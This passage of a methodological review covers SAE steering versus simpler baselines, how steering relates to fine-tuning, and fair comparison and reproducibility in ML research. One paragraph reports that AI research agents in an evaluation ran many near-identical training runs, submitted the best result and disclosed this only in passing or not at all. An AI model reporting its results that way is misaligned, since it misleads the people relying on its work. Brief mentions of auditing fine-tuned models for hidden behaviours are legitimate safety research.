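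Other researchers have gone back to a model's own neurons, which need no dictionary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are easier to describe than most researchers had assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons without using labelled examples and tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. If these findings hold up, an SAE would be worth training only if it revealed something that the neurons do not.

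Two leading laboratories have since changed their priorities. Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They cited their own probing results as well as negative results on unlearning and, in the AxBench benchmark, on steering, but they still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. In December 2025, the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move from reverse-engineering models towards solving specific safety problems.

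Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor reasoning that models do not write down. These reasons favour faster results from interpretability in general, so the change is not in itself evidence against SAEs.

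## Comparing steering methods that add a direction to activations

Researchers also use SAE features to steer models by adding a feature's direction to the activations. In *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for controlling what a model writes, SAEs did worse than a much simpler method, which finds a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. Both methods provably apply their directions in the same way, so any difference in their scores must come from the direction, its label or its strength.

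### The shared operation

The simplest form of steering replaces an activation vector $x$ with $x + mv$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $m$ is its strength. Suppose $x$ is the output of a linear layer with input $u$, weights $W$ and bias $b$. Then

$$(Wu + b) + mv = Wu + (b + mv)$$

Adding a steering vector to a layer's output gives the same result on every input as adding it to the layer's bias. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to describe steering as a special case of changing a model's parameters. The identity requires the same vector and strength at every token, so a method that steers only the prompt, or varies the strength from token to token, is not equivalent to changing the bias.

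The position of the bias also matters. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Steering usually changes this total, while bias-only fine-tuning usually changes a bias inside the block. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) warns that the two can train differently. They are still identical if the bias belongs to the last layer of the block and that layer's output is added directly to the stream. They differ if another operation comes in between, as in Gemma 2, which normalizes the output of each part of a block before adding it to the stream.

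Clamping looks like a different operation. It encodes $x$ with an SAE, sets feature $f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes the result to get new activations, and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. Changing the feature from $z_f(x)$ to $\alpha$ moves the reconstruction by $(\alpha - z_f(x))\,d_f$, where $d_f$ is the feature's direction in the decoder. The new activation vector is therefore

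$$\hat{x} + (\alpha - z_f(x))\,d_f + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (\alpha - z_f(x))\,d_f$$

The reconstruction cancels, so this holds however badly the SAE reconstructs the activations. With $\alpha = 100$, clamping adds $100\,d_f$ where the feature was off, $70\,d_f$ where it was at 30, and $-20\,d_f$ where it was at 120. Most features are off on most tokens, and on those tokens clamping is the same as adding a constant vector.

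This result requires adding the error term back. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines a version of steering that replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction and leaves the error out, which also deletes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### Where the direction comes from

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort steering methods by three sources of direction: differences between activations, optimization, and learned dictionaries such as SAEs. The standard difference method is the difference of means,

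$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in \text{with}} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in \text{without}} x_i$$

where the sums run over the activations from $n_+$ examples with the concept and $n_-$ without it.

A linear probe also provides a direction, but the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering. Suppose the activations are $(1+n, n)$ when the concept is present and $(n, n)$ when it is absent, where $n$ is noise with mean zero. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$. A probe detects the concept better with $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second activation cancels the noise. But steering along $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second activation, which doesn't depend on the concept.

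### Where the match with fine-tuning ends

Most fine-tuning changes weights as well as biases. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular form, adds a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a layer's weights. This shifts the layer's output by

$$BA\,u = \sum_i v_i\,(c_i \cdot u)$$

where $v_i$ is a column of $B$ and $c_i$ is a row of $A$. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as conditional steering, because each direction is fixed but its strength depends on the input. If $c_i \cdot u$ is 2 for one prompt and −2 for another, LoRA pushes the two in opposite directions, which no constant vector can do.

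A trained LoRA may still end up close to a constant vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports such a case on a task where the model had to infer something its training data only implied. The researchers extracted a single direction from the shifts the LoRA produced and used it as a fixed steering vector. This vector matched the LoRA on early layers, but its results varied more and generalized less well.

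Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive a broader link, which holds only to first order. Consider a block component that computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinearity, and let $a = W_1 x$. Small changes to its input or to its weights change its output by approximately

$$\text{steering: } W_2\big[\phi'(a) \odot W_1 \Delta x\big], \qquad \text{fine-tuning: } W_2\big[\phi'(a) \odot \Delta W_1 x\big] + \Delta W_2\,\phi(a)$$

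where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The first terms match if $W_1 \Delta x = \Delta W_1 x$, so the steering vector generally has to change with the input. Steering before the component has no counterpart to the last term, although steering after it can supply one. The neglected terms grow with the square of the change, and Adila and colleagues say that the link may break when changes are large.

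They also prove that fine-tuning and steering can express different functions. Suppose a block computes $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, which has a slope of 2 above zero and 1 below it. If fine-tuning changes only the weight on the ReLU, the slope below zero stays at 1. If steering rescales the block's whole output, the slope above zero stays twice the slope below it. Halving the weight on the ReLU and then doubling the output gives a slope of 3 above zero and 2 below it, which neither method can produce alone.

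In the experiments, input-dependent steering with small trained matrices at every layer came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, on average over six tasks. Steering with a single trained vector per layer, the form that reduces to a bias, fell short by an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model.

How much performance a constant vector loses also depends on what the model is trained to learn. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained vectors nearly matched full reinforcement learning on mathematics, and that LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports similar results for image and video models. But when supervised fine-tuning taught a model to draw fictional people it had never seen, steering vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain. Recovering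 the gain from reinforcement learning shows that steering performs similarly, not that the two are identical, despite the "is" in the second paper's title.

### How AxBench scored the methods

AxBench uses four locations, two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per location. The concepts are automatically generated descriptions of SAE features from the website Neuronpedia, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept. Generating the examples cost less than one cent per concept.

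Each method was then tested on adding the concept to answers to ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. In a later study that used the same scoring, a model steered towards alcohol translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. Its answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. A model steered towards China recommended Beijing when asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and its answer scored zero.

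Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the best strength and five more to test it. The prompting baseline placed a prompt written by GPT-4o-mini before each instruction. LoReFT learns a low-rank change to the activations, and ReFT-r1, which the AxBench paper introduced, trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept.

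| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
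| Trained vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting did best overall. The difference of means beat SAE features at every location, but less decisively than the title, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests. In head-to-head comparisons, it won on about 64% of concepts at the earlier layer of each model, but on only 52% to 55% at the later one. Both methods scored far below fine-tuning.

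The probe's low score fits the earlier example. Probes detected concepts about as well as the difference of means did (average AUCs of 0.940 and 0.942) but steered less than half as well.

Clamping scored lower than addition at all four locations, for example 0.063 against 0.177 at the first. This is surprising, because the two methods add the same vector wherever the feature is off. The AxBench formula for clamping may explain the gap, because it subtracts the encoder's raw score for the feature, without the activation function that would turn low scores into zero. If the code does the same, the added amount varies from token to token even where the feature is off. That would also help explain why weak clamping affected the model much as strong clamping did, a trend that Wu, Arora and colleagues call odd.

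The trained vector's score near zero shows why a type of method shouldn't be judged by one implementation. Xu and colleagues later tested ten AxBench concepts on the 9B model at layer 20, where a trained vector scored 1.45, LoRA 1.52 and the difference of means 1.06. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, since the model scored 0.50 on the ten concepts without steering, but the trained vector went from last place to nearly matching LoRA. Part of the reason may be that AxBench trained the vector at one strength and then tested it at others. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that sampling different strengths during training made it much more stable.

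### Selecting SAE features by their effects

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used the wrong SAE features. Some features respond to a concept in the input but do little to produce it in the output. To find features that affect the output, they amplified each one on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured whether the words most associated with its direction became more likely. They used this measurement to give each feature an output score and discarded those with low scores.

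| SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering accounts for about 70% of the total rise at layer 20 but only a quarter of it at layer 31. The rest appeared before any filtering, so it must come from other differences between the setups, perhaps including the omitted error term.

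Filtering also removes concepts from the test, so the filtered scores average only the concepts whose features passed, while the published LoRA score covers all 500. *From Input to Output* (2026) addresses this by measuring scores with different shares of the concepts retained. On the 2B model, its filter did 23% better than no filter and 31% better than the output-score filter. If both figures use the same measure, the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is more favourable to filtering in general, since choosing features by their effect on the model's word probabilities raised steering scores on all three models in its comparison.

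### The rebuttal with supervised labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the labels as well as the features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that this activity predicted best. Their matching score heavily penalized features that were active in posts without the tag. They dropped tags with few posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum.

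Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping SAE features. They tried 20 strengths from 100 to 575 and chose one for each pair by cross-validation on 20 instructions. On several forums, the SAE features scored close to AxBench's published result for LoRA, but prompting still did better. They tuned their procedure on one layer and seven forums, and the improvement also appeared on a layer they set aside. However, they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

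Several things changed between the two studies, and the evidence for the effect of each varies.

| Element | AxBench | Rebuttal | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and labels | Automatic descriptions of features | Tags chosen by forum users | Prompting scores rose too, so the new concepts are probably easier |
| Feature choice | The feature behind each description | The 50 best matches per forum | Selected features beat random ones even with their original descriptions |
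| Strength | 14 values, five instructions | 20 values, cross-validation on 20 instructions | No separate test |
| Operation | Addition | Clamping | Clamping did worse in AxBench |
| SAEs | Less sparse | Sparser | Changing sparsity made little difference |

The AxBench paper describes choosing a strength separately for every concept, but Jørgensen and Hansen say it uses one value for all features and present choosing a strength for each feature as a departure. The difference is therefore probably that their search is finer and less noisy. That search is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because in the rebuttal, 100 random features with their original descriptions scored about as poorly as SAE features had in AxBench.

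Feature choice has the clearest support. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original descriptions, the features their procedure selected steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. The labels probably matter too, both because simple tags are easier for any method to work into an answer, which would explain why prompting improved, and because accurate labels help SAEs in particular. On the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed with the new labels but remained with the old ones.

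The claim that SAEs nearly match LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and the SAE scores come from the tags. If the tags are easier for prompting, they are probably easier for LoRA too. The rebuttal's title, which states that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", has the same problem, because the difference of means was also tested only on AxBench's concepts.

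AxBench's result for the simple baseline, the difference of means, needs the same scrutiny. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features. If a description is wrong, the SAE steers towards what its feature really represents and scores lower. The difference of means is unaffected because it learns from examples written to fit the description. AxBench therefore tested SAE features together with their labels, and Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores. Using the training examples to pick a better feature for each concept raised the average detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse, so better labels alone may not be enough if the feature has little effect on the output.

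AxBench's practical advice to try a prompt first still holds for someone who starts with a written description of a concept. The forum data could help answer a separate question, whether SAE directions are worse than differences of means. The tagged posts provide examples with and without each topic, so researchers could compute a difference of means for every tag and compare it with the matching SAE feature, using the same layer, instructions and search over steering strengths.

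## Comparing a method fairly with its reduced form, and how often gains survive

The two studies of steering with SAE features differed in so many ways that we can't tell from their scores alone what caused the gap. A matched comparison avoids this problem by changing only the method.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Implement the reduced form in the same code as the new method. This catches gains that come from software. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested one 7-billion-parameter model on the same competition problems with two evaluation programs. It scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, although they averaged only three runs, so part of the gap may be chance.
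2. Train both methods on the same data from the same starting model. Otherwise, a method that its authors release together with a better dataset can get the credit for the data.
3. Give both methods the same number of tuning trials, over ranges that suit each one. This catches gains over a badly tuned baseline.
4. Choose settings on held-out data, then score the chosen settings on data used for nothing else. This catches settings that happen to suit the test questions.
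5. Add a null baseline, such as an untrained model, a random direction or a version with the learning switched off. This catches tests on which almost anything scores well, as the partly random SAEs did on some measures.
6. Repeat the experiment with several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training and in sampling answers. This catches lucky runs.
7. Report an interval for the difference between the methods. This catches gaps that are too small for the test to detect, and also ties that could hide a large gap.
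8. Remove the claimed novelty and nothing else, then retune. This catches gains that come from another change the authors made at the same time.

Later steps cannot correct mistakes in earlier ones. If the baseline is badly tuned, for example, running 50 seeds gives a very precise estimate of the gap between the methods, but that gap still includes the effect of the bad tuning.

### How much unequal tuning is worth

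Suppose two methods are equally good. Each one's score depends on its settings, and across settings both sets of scores follow the same normal distribution. Trying more settings raises the best score we expect to find:

| Number of trials | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If researchers give their own method 20 trials and the baseline 4, their method will lead by 1.87 − 1.03 = 0.84 standard deviations on average even if it has no real advantage. That is a lead of 2.5 points if scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. It will also win 83% of the time, because the best of the 24 trials is equally likely to be any of them, and 20 belong to that method. Running the baseline only at its published defaults amounts to a single trial, which raises the expected lead to 1.87 standard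 deviations unless the defaults are better than a typical setting.

Scoring the chosen settings on held-out data only partly solves this problem. The lead disappears if scores differ across settings purely by chance, but if some settings really are better, the method with more trials has probably found a better one, and its lead persists. When half the variance in scores is due to chance, the expected lead falls from 0.84 to 0.42 standard deviations on held-out data.

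Experiments on optimizers show how large the effect can be. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, and AdamW has long been the standard one for training language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined an AdamW recipe that many papers had used as a baseline for models with about 100 million parameters. Tuning only its learning rate made training up to twice as fast, which matches the speed-up over AdamW claimed for several new optimizers.

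Using the same settings for both methods can also make the comparison unfair. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Fixing it at 0.1 for both would have favoured AdamW.

Many baselines get no tuning. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes AI agents that tried to improve on published methods for 20 scientific benchmarks. For 10 of the 20 starting points, the source papers had used only fixed settings. To check whether tuning explained the agents' gains, the researchers gave the same agent the same computing budget but let it change only settings. The restricted agent did much worse than the unrestricted one on every benchmark in this test, so tuning alone did not explain most of the improvement. On one benchmark, the gain was 4.3 with tuning alone and 46.4 when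 the agent could also replace the underlying network.

### Selection, seeds and null baselines

Picking the best of several candidates also inflates its score, an effect called the winner's curse. *Bad Genius* (2026) reports an example involving harnesses, the code around a language model that manages its tools and prompts. One method chose the best of nine harnesses, which scored 84.4% against 81.1% for the starting version. On separate data, the chosen harness scored 9.8% below the unmodified one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies how the winner's curse affects comparisons between tuned systems and defaults.

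AI agents that do research can make the same mistake on a larger scale. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents in an evaluation called InnovationEval ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the effect of selection.

Tuning on the test set distorts a comparison less when every method is tuned that way. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compares tuning on validation data with tuning on test data. Test-tuned models had an unfair advantage over validation-tuned ones, but the ranking rarely changed when all the models were test-tuned. Old results from comparisons where every model was test-tuned can therefore still be useful for ranking methods, even if the scores are too high.

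*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of systems that learn to detect faked medical images, shows why researchers need both multiple seeds and a null baseline. One configuration scored 87.0, the best in the study, but two more runs of it scored 76.5 and 74.5. Its average of 79.3 was no better than that of a control that did no learning. Another configuration averaged 84.0, which is 4.5 points above the control, and the paper calls this a genuine improvement. The evidence for that gain is weak, because the average comes from two runs that differ by 5 points.

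### Testing the novelty by itself

New methods often change several things at once. Suppose a method combines a new loss with longer training and scores 60, while the baseline scores 54. Without the new loss but with the longer training, it scores 59. The new loss therefore adds 1 point, and the longer training adds the other 5.

Adding the new loss to the original baseline also helps. If this gives 57, the loss adds 3 points without longer training but only 1 point with it, so the gains from the two changes partly overlap. A paper that reports only the 3-point gain can make the loss look three times as valuable as one that reports only the 1-point gain.

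The full method and its reduced form each need their own tuning, because removing a component can change the best settings. Wen and colleagues found that doubling the best learning rate shrank the lead of one optimizer, Soap, over another, Mars. Without retuning, an experiment that removes a component may measure the effect of a poor learning rate instead of the effect of the removal.

### Word embeddings and metric learning

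In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved a reduction for word2vec, a popular way to represent words as vectors. One of its training methods learns to distinguish real pairs of words and neighbouring words from random pairs. Let $n_{wc}$ be the number of times word $w$ appears near word $c$, let $n_w$ and $n_c$ be the number of pairs that contain each word, and let $N$ be the total number of pairs. If training uses $k$ random pairs for every real one, the part of the objective that depends on the dot product $s$ of the two words' vectors is

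$$n_{wc} \log \sigma(s) + k\,\frac{n_w n_c}{N} \log \sigma(-s), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s = \log \frac{n_{wc}\,N}{n_w n_c} - \log k$$

The first term is pointwise mutual information, which researchers had long computed directly from word counts. If two words appear together eight times as often as they would by chance and $k = 5$, the best dot product is $\log 8 - \log 5 = 0.47$. Word2vec therefore factorizes a matrix of shifted mutual information into word vectors.

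Word2vec and matrix factorization share this optimum only when the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value. With fewer dimensions, both methods have to trade off errors across pairs. Word2vec gives more weight to common pairs, while standard matrix factorization weights all pairs equally, so the two can produce different vectors.

The proof did not explain why word2vec had outperformed older count-based methods in experiments. In 2015, Levy, Goldberg and Ido Dagan traced much of its advantage to settings and design choices, such as how it treated rare and frequent words. When they applied the same choices to the count-based methods, these improved by similar amounts. The remaining differences were mostly small or confined to particular tasks, and no method was best overall.

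A 2020 re-evaluation of metric learning reached a similar conclusion without an equivalence proof. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers from the previous four years had claimed large advances, sometimes more than doubling the accuracy of much older methods. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found that many of these papers had used stronger networks for the new methods or had tuned on the test set. When they compared the loss functions using the same network and proper tuning, the improvements over time were marginal at best.

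### Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other teams had trained to solve mathematics problems, using the same software and hardware throughout. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning. AIME has 30 problems a year, and MATH500 has 500. The scores are percentages, averaged over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH500, with the standard deviation across runs.

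| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

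The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged DeepScaleR to be the only version with robust gains.

A single AIME run is a poor basis for such claims. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, two runs of that model would differ by at least two questions (6.7 points) almost half the time.

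However, the retest may be too strict on some models. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the range of the starting model's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3 leads the starting model by 6.0 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of about 2.3, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. On AIME 2025 its lead is 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6. The gain on the 2024 problems may therefore be real but specific to them, which is still a reason not to treat it as a general improvement in reasoning.

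The runs in this study repeat the sampling of answers, but each version was trained only once, on its own training data. The results can therefore be used to compare the released models, but not the training algorithms.

Other gains held up. Reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter base model raised its MATH500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%, although the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models also produced consistent gains. One such model, OpenThinker, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the instruction-tuned model in the comparison. This shows the value of good worked solutions, but not that supervised fine-tuning is a better algorithm than reinforcement learning, because the models had different data and starting points.

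### Optimizers for training language models

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They measured speed-up by estimating how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same final loss.

No optimizer achieved a speed-up above 1.4× over a well-tuned AdamW, though many earlier papers had claimed about 2×. The largest gains came from optimizers such as Muon and Soap, which transform each gradient matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Their speed-up was about 1.3× on most of the smaller models and 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. After training on 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.2% over ten benchmarks and Muon 67.0%.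 The original Soap paper was one of the few to tune its AdamW baseline separately, and its claim of 1.4× was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

The decline with size is in dispute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as models grow. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed close to 1.4× faster than a well-tuned AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speed-up quickly vanished when these settings were scaled incorrectly.

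Wen and colleagues chose the settings for their largest models by extrapolating from smaller ones. They checked the extrapolation with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. If the extrapolation worked less well for Muon, their comparison would understate Muon's speed-up. The studies also used different data and model shapes, so poor extrapolation is only one possible explanation.

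Small errors in tuning matter here because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. By the same estimate, speed-ups of 1.1× and 1.4× differ by only about 1.2% in loss.

Batch size, the amount of data in each update, can also change the ranking. In another benchmark, Mars and an optimizer called AdEMAMix did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because that benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise in the gradients, which helps more when batches are small.

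### Verdicts on the cases examined here

The table summarizes how the main claims have fared. "Gone" means that a fair test found no reliable gain, which does not rule out a small one. One of the gains that held has further support from Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments on Mistral 7B, where every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise loss on both chat benchmarks.

| Claimed gain | Verdict | Main evidence |
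|---|---|---|
| Variants of DPO over plain DPO | Gone | None of 20 variants was significantly better on a small model |
| One-stage training with ORPO | Gone | Separate stages gave much better results |
| Pairwise over pointwise preference losses | Kept | Clear on 7B and 8B chat models, mixed at 3B |
| Explicit over implicit reward models | Reduced | Held on new chat answers, reversed on new subjects |
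| Two-stage RLHF over DPO | Kept | 10 to 12 points on summaries with the same human data |
| Large groups in GRPO | Reduced | Two answers per prompt gave most of the improvement |
| MaxRL over GRPO | Kept | Mainly when the model has several attempts |
| Curvature correction in data attribution | Kept | Large in one retraining test, small on some other tasks |
| AttnLRP over gradient × input | Kept | Better in all three comparisons on cell data |
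| SAE probes over linear probes | Gone | No average gain once strong baselines were available |
| Fully trained over partly random SAEs | Reduced | Clear for reconstruction, smaller for probing and editing |
| SAE steering against difference of means | Disputed | The rebuttal did not test both on its new concepts |
| Reinforcement learning on a distilled 1.5B model | Reduced | DeepScaleR's gain held, and several others did not |
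| New optimizers over AdamW | Reduced | At most 1.4×, with disagreement about larger models |

### Why the verdicts do not give a survival rate

The share of rows marked "kept" does not measure how often new methods deliver real gains, because researchers are more likely to retest a claim that looks suspicious or has a plausible simpler explanation. If 70 of 100 claimed gains were real, and researchers retested 10 of those and 20 of the 30 false ones, only a third of the retested gains would survive.

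Publication can distort the survival rate in either direction. If every failed gain is published but only half of the confirmations are, the published survival rate in this example falls to 20%. If conferences instead accept all the confirmations but reject half of the papers that report failures, it rises to 50%. *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences should create a track for refutations and critiques, which would make failed gains easier to publish.

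Audits of whole conferences reduce the first problem, because auditors do not select papers that look suspicious. In July 2026, the company SAI audited all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only 8. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives these figures out of 105 completed reproductions, while *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives them out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. About 8% or 9% of papers therefore passed the 80% threshold, depending on which total is right. Oral papers were only 0.7% of submissions, so they may not be typical.

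These audits mostly check whether others can reproduce a paper's results, not whether its gain survives a fair comparison. A paper with a badly tuned baseline can pass because the unfair comparison is reproducible. A missing file can also cause a paper with a real gain to fail. Four of the papers in SAI's audit relied on models that were no longer available.

A failed reproduction can also be the auditor's fault. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked four AI agents to reproduce one main result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers with released code, data and trained models, and on 15% of those with no released code. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so many stopped too early. The sample does not represent the conference, because the researchers chose papers by what had been released and took the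 cheapest first within each group.

A public challenge covered far more papers, but participants chose which ones to test (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* summarises the results for 2,226 papers. About 51% had at least one verified claim, and 23% had at least one falsified or contested claim. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Under the challenge's rules, fully falsifying a claim earned as many points as fully reproducing it (Hugging Face, 2026), so the scoring did not directly favour either outcome, though it could still favour papers that took few resources to test.

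Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, did use a random sample of 100 empirical papers from the main track of NeurIPS 2025. They had an AI system compare the papers' claims with their code, and it found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect. The system could find the code behind every result it tried to trace in only 8% of papers. This is good evidence that papers often don't match their code, but the study did not test whether any method beats a tuned baseline.

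Estimating how often gains survive would require a similar random sample of claimed gains, with a new matched comparison for each one. According to 机器之心, the median cost of fully reproducing a paper in SAI's audit was about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each. At those prices, reproducing 100 randomly chosen papers would probably cost over $1 million, not counting any extra tuning of the baselines.

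## What a reduction shows about progress

Someone who has seen many methods reduce to older ones might conclude that alignment research is standing still. The argument runs:

1. Methods presented as new keep reducing to older ones.
2. A method that reduces to an older one adds nothing.
3. So the field has not advanced.

The evidence that new methods reduce to older ones varies in strength. On ReLU networks, ε-LRP gives exactly the same attributions as gradient × input, but DPO shares only an optimum with RLHF, and only under certain conditions. Nobody knows what share of new methods reduce to older ones, because researchers choose which methods to examine. Even if all of them did, that wouldn't show a lack of progress, because a method that reduces to an older one can still add something.

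### What a reducible method can add

It can cost less. DPO, for example, needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

A reduction can also carry results from one literature to another. Suppose a network computes $S = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero because the ReLU is off, so gradient × input assigns $x$ an attribution of zero. Because ε-LRP is identical to gradient × input on such networks, we can conclude without an experiment that it fails here too.

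Writing methods in a common form can show which design choice matters. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this for preference losses and found that the choice between comparing two answers and scoring each one separately matters more than the choice of score. Sometimes the reduction is itself a new contribution. Sullivan and Koller used the equality they proved to find and correct a flaw in GRPO, and Davis and Recht's proof shows how to weight answers to optimize almost any increasing function of the success rate.

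### Better engineering or better alignment

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the papers claimed better alignment, not gains in understanding or engineering. Reaching RLHF's optimum at half the cost saves money but does not make the model more honest.

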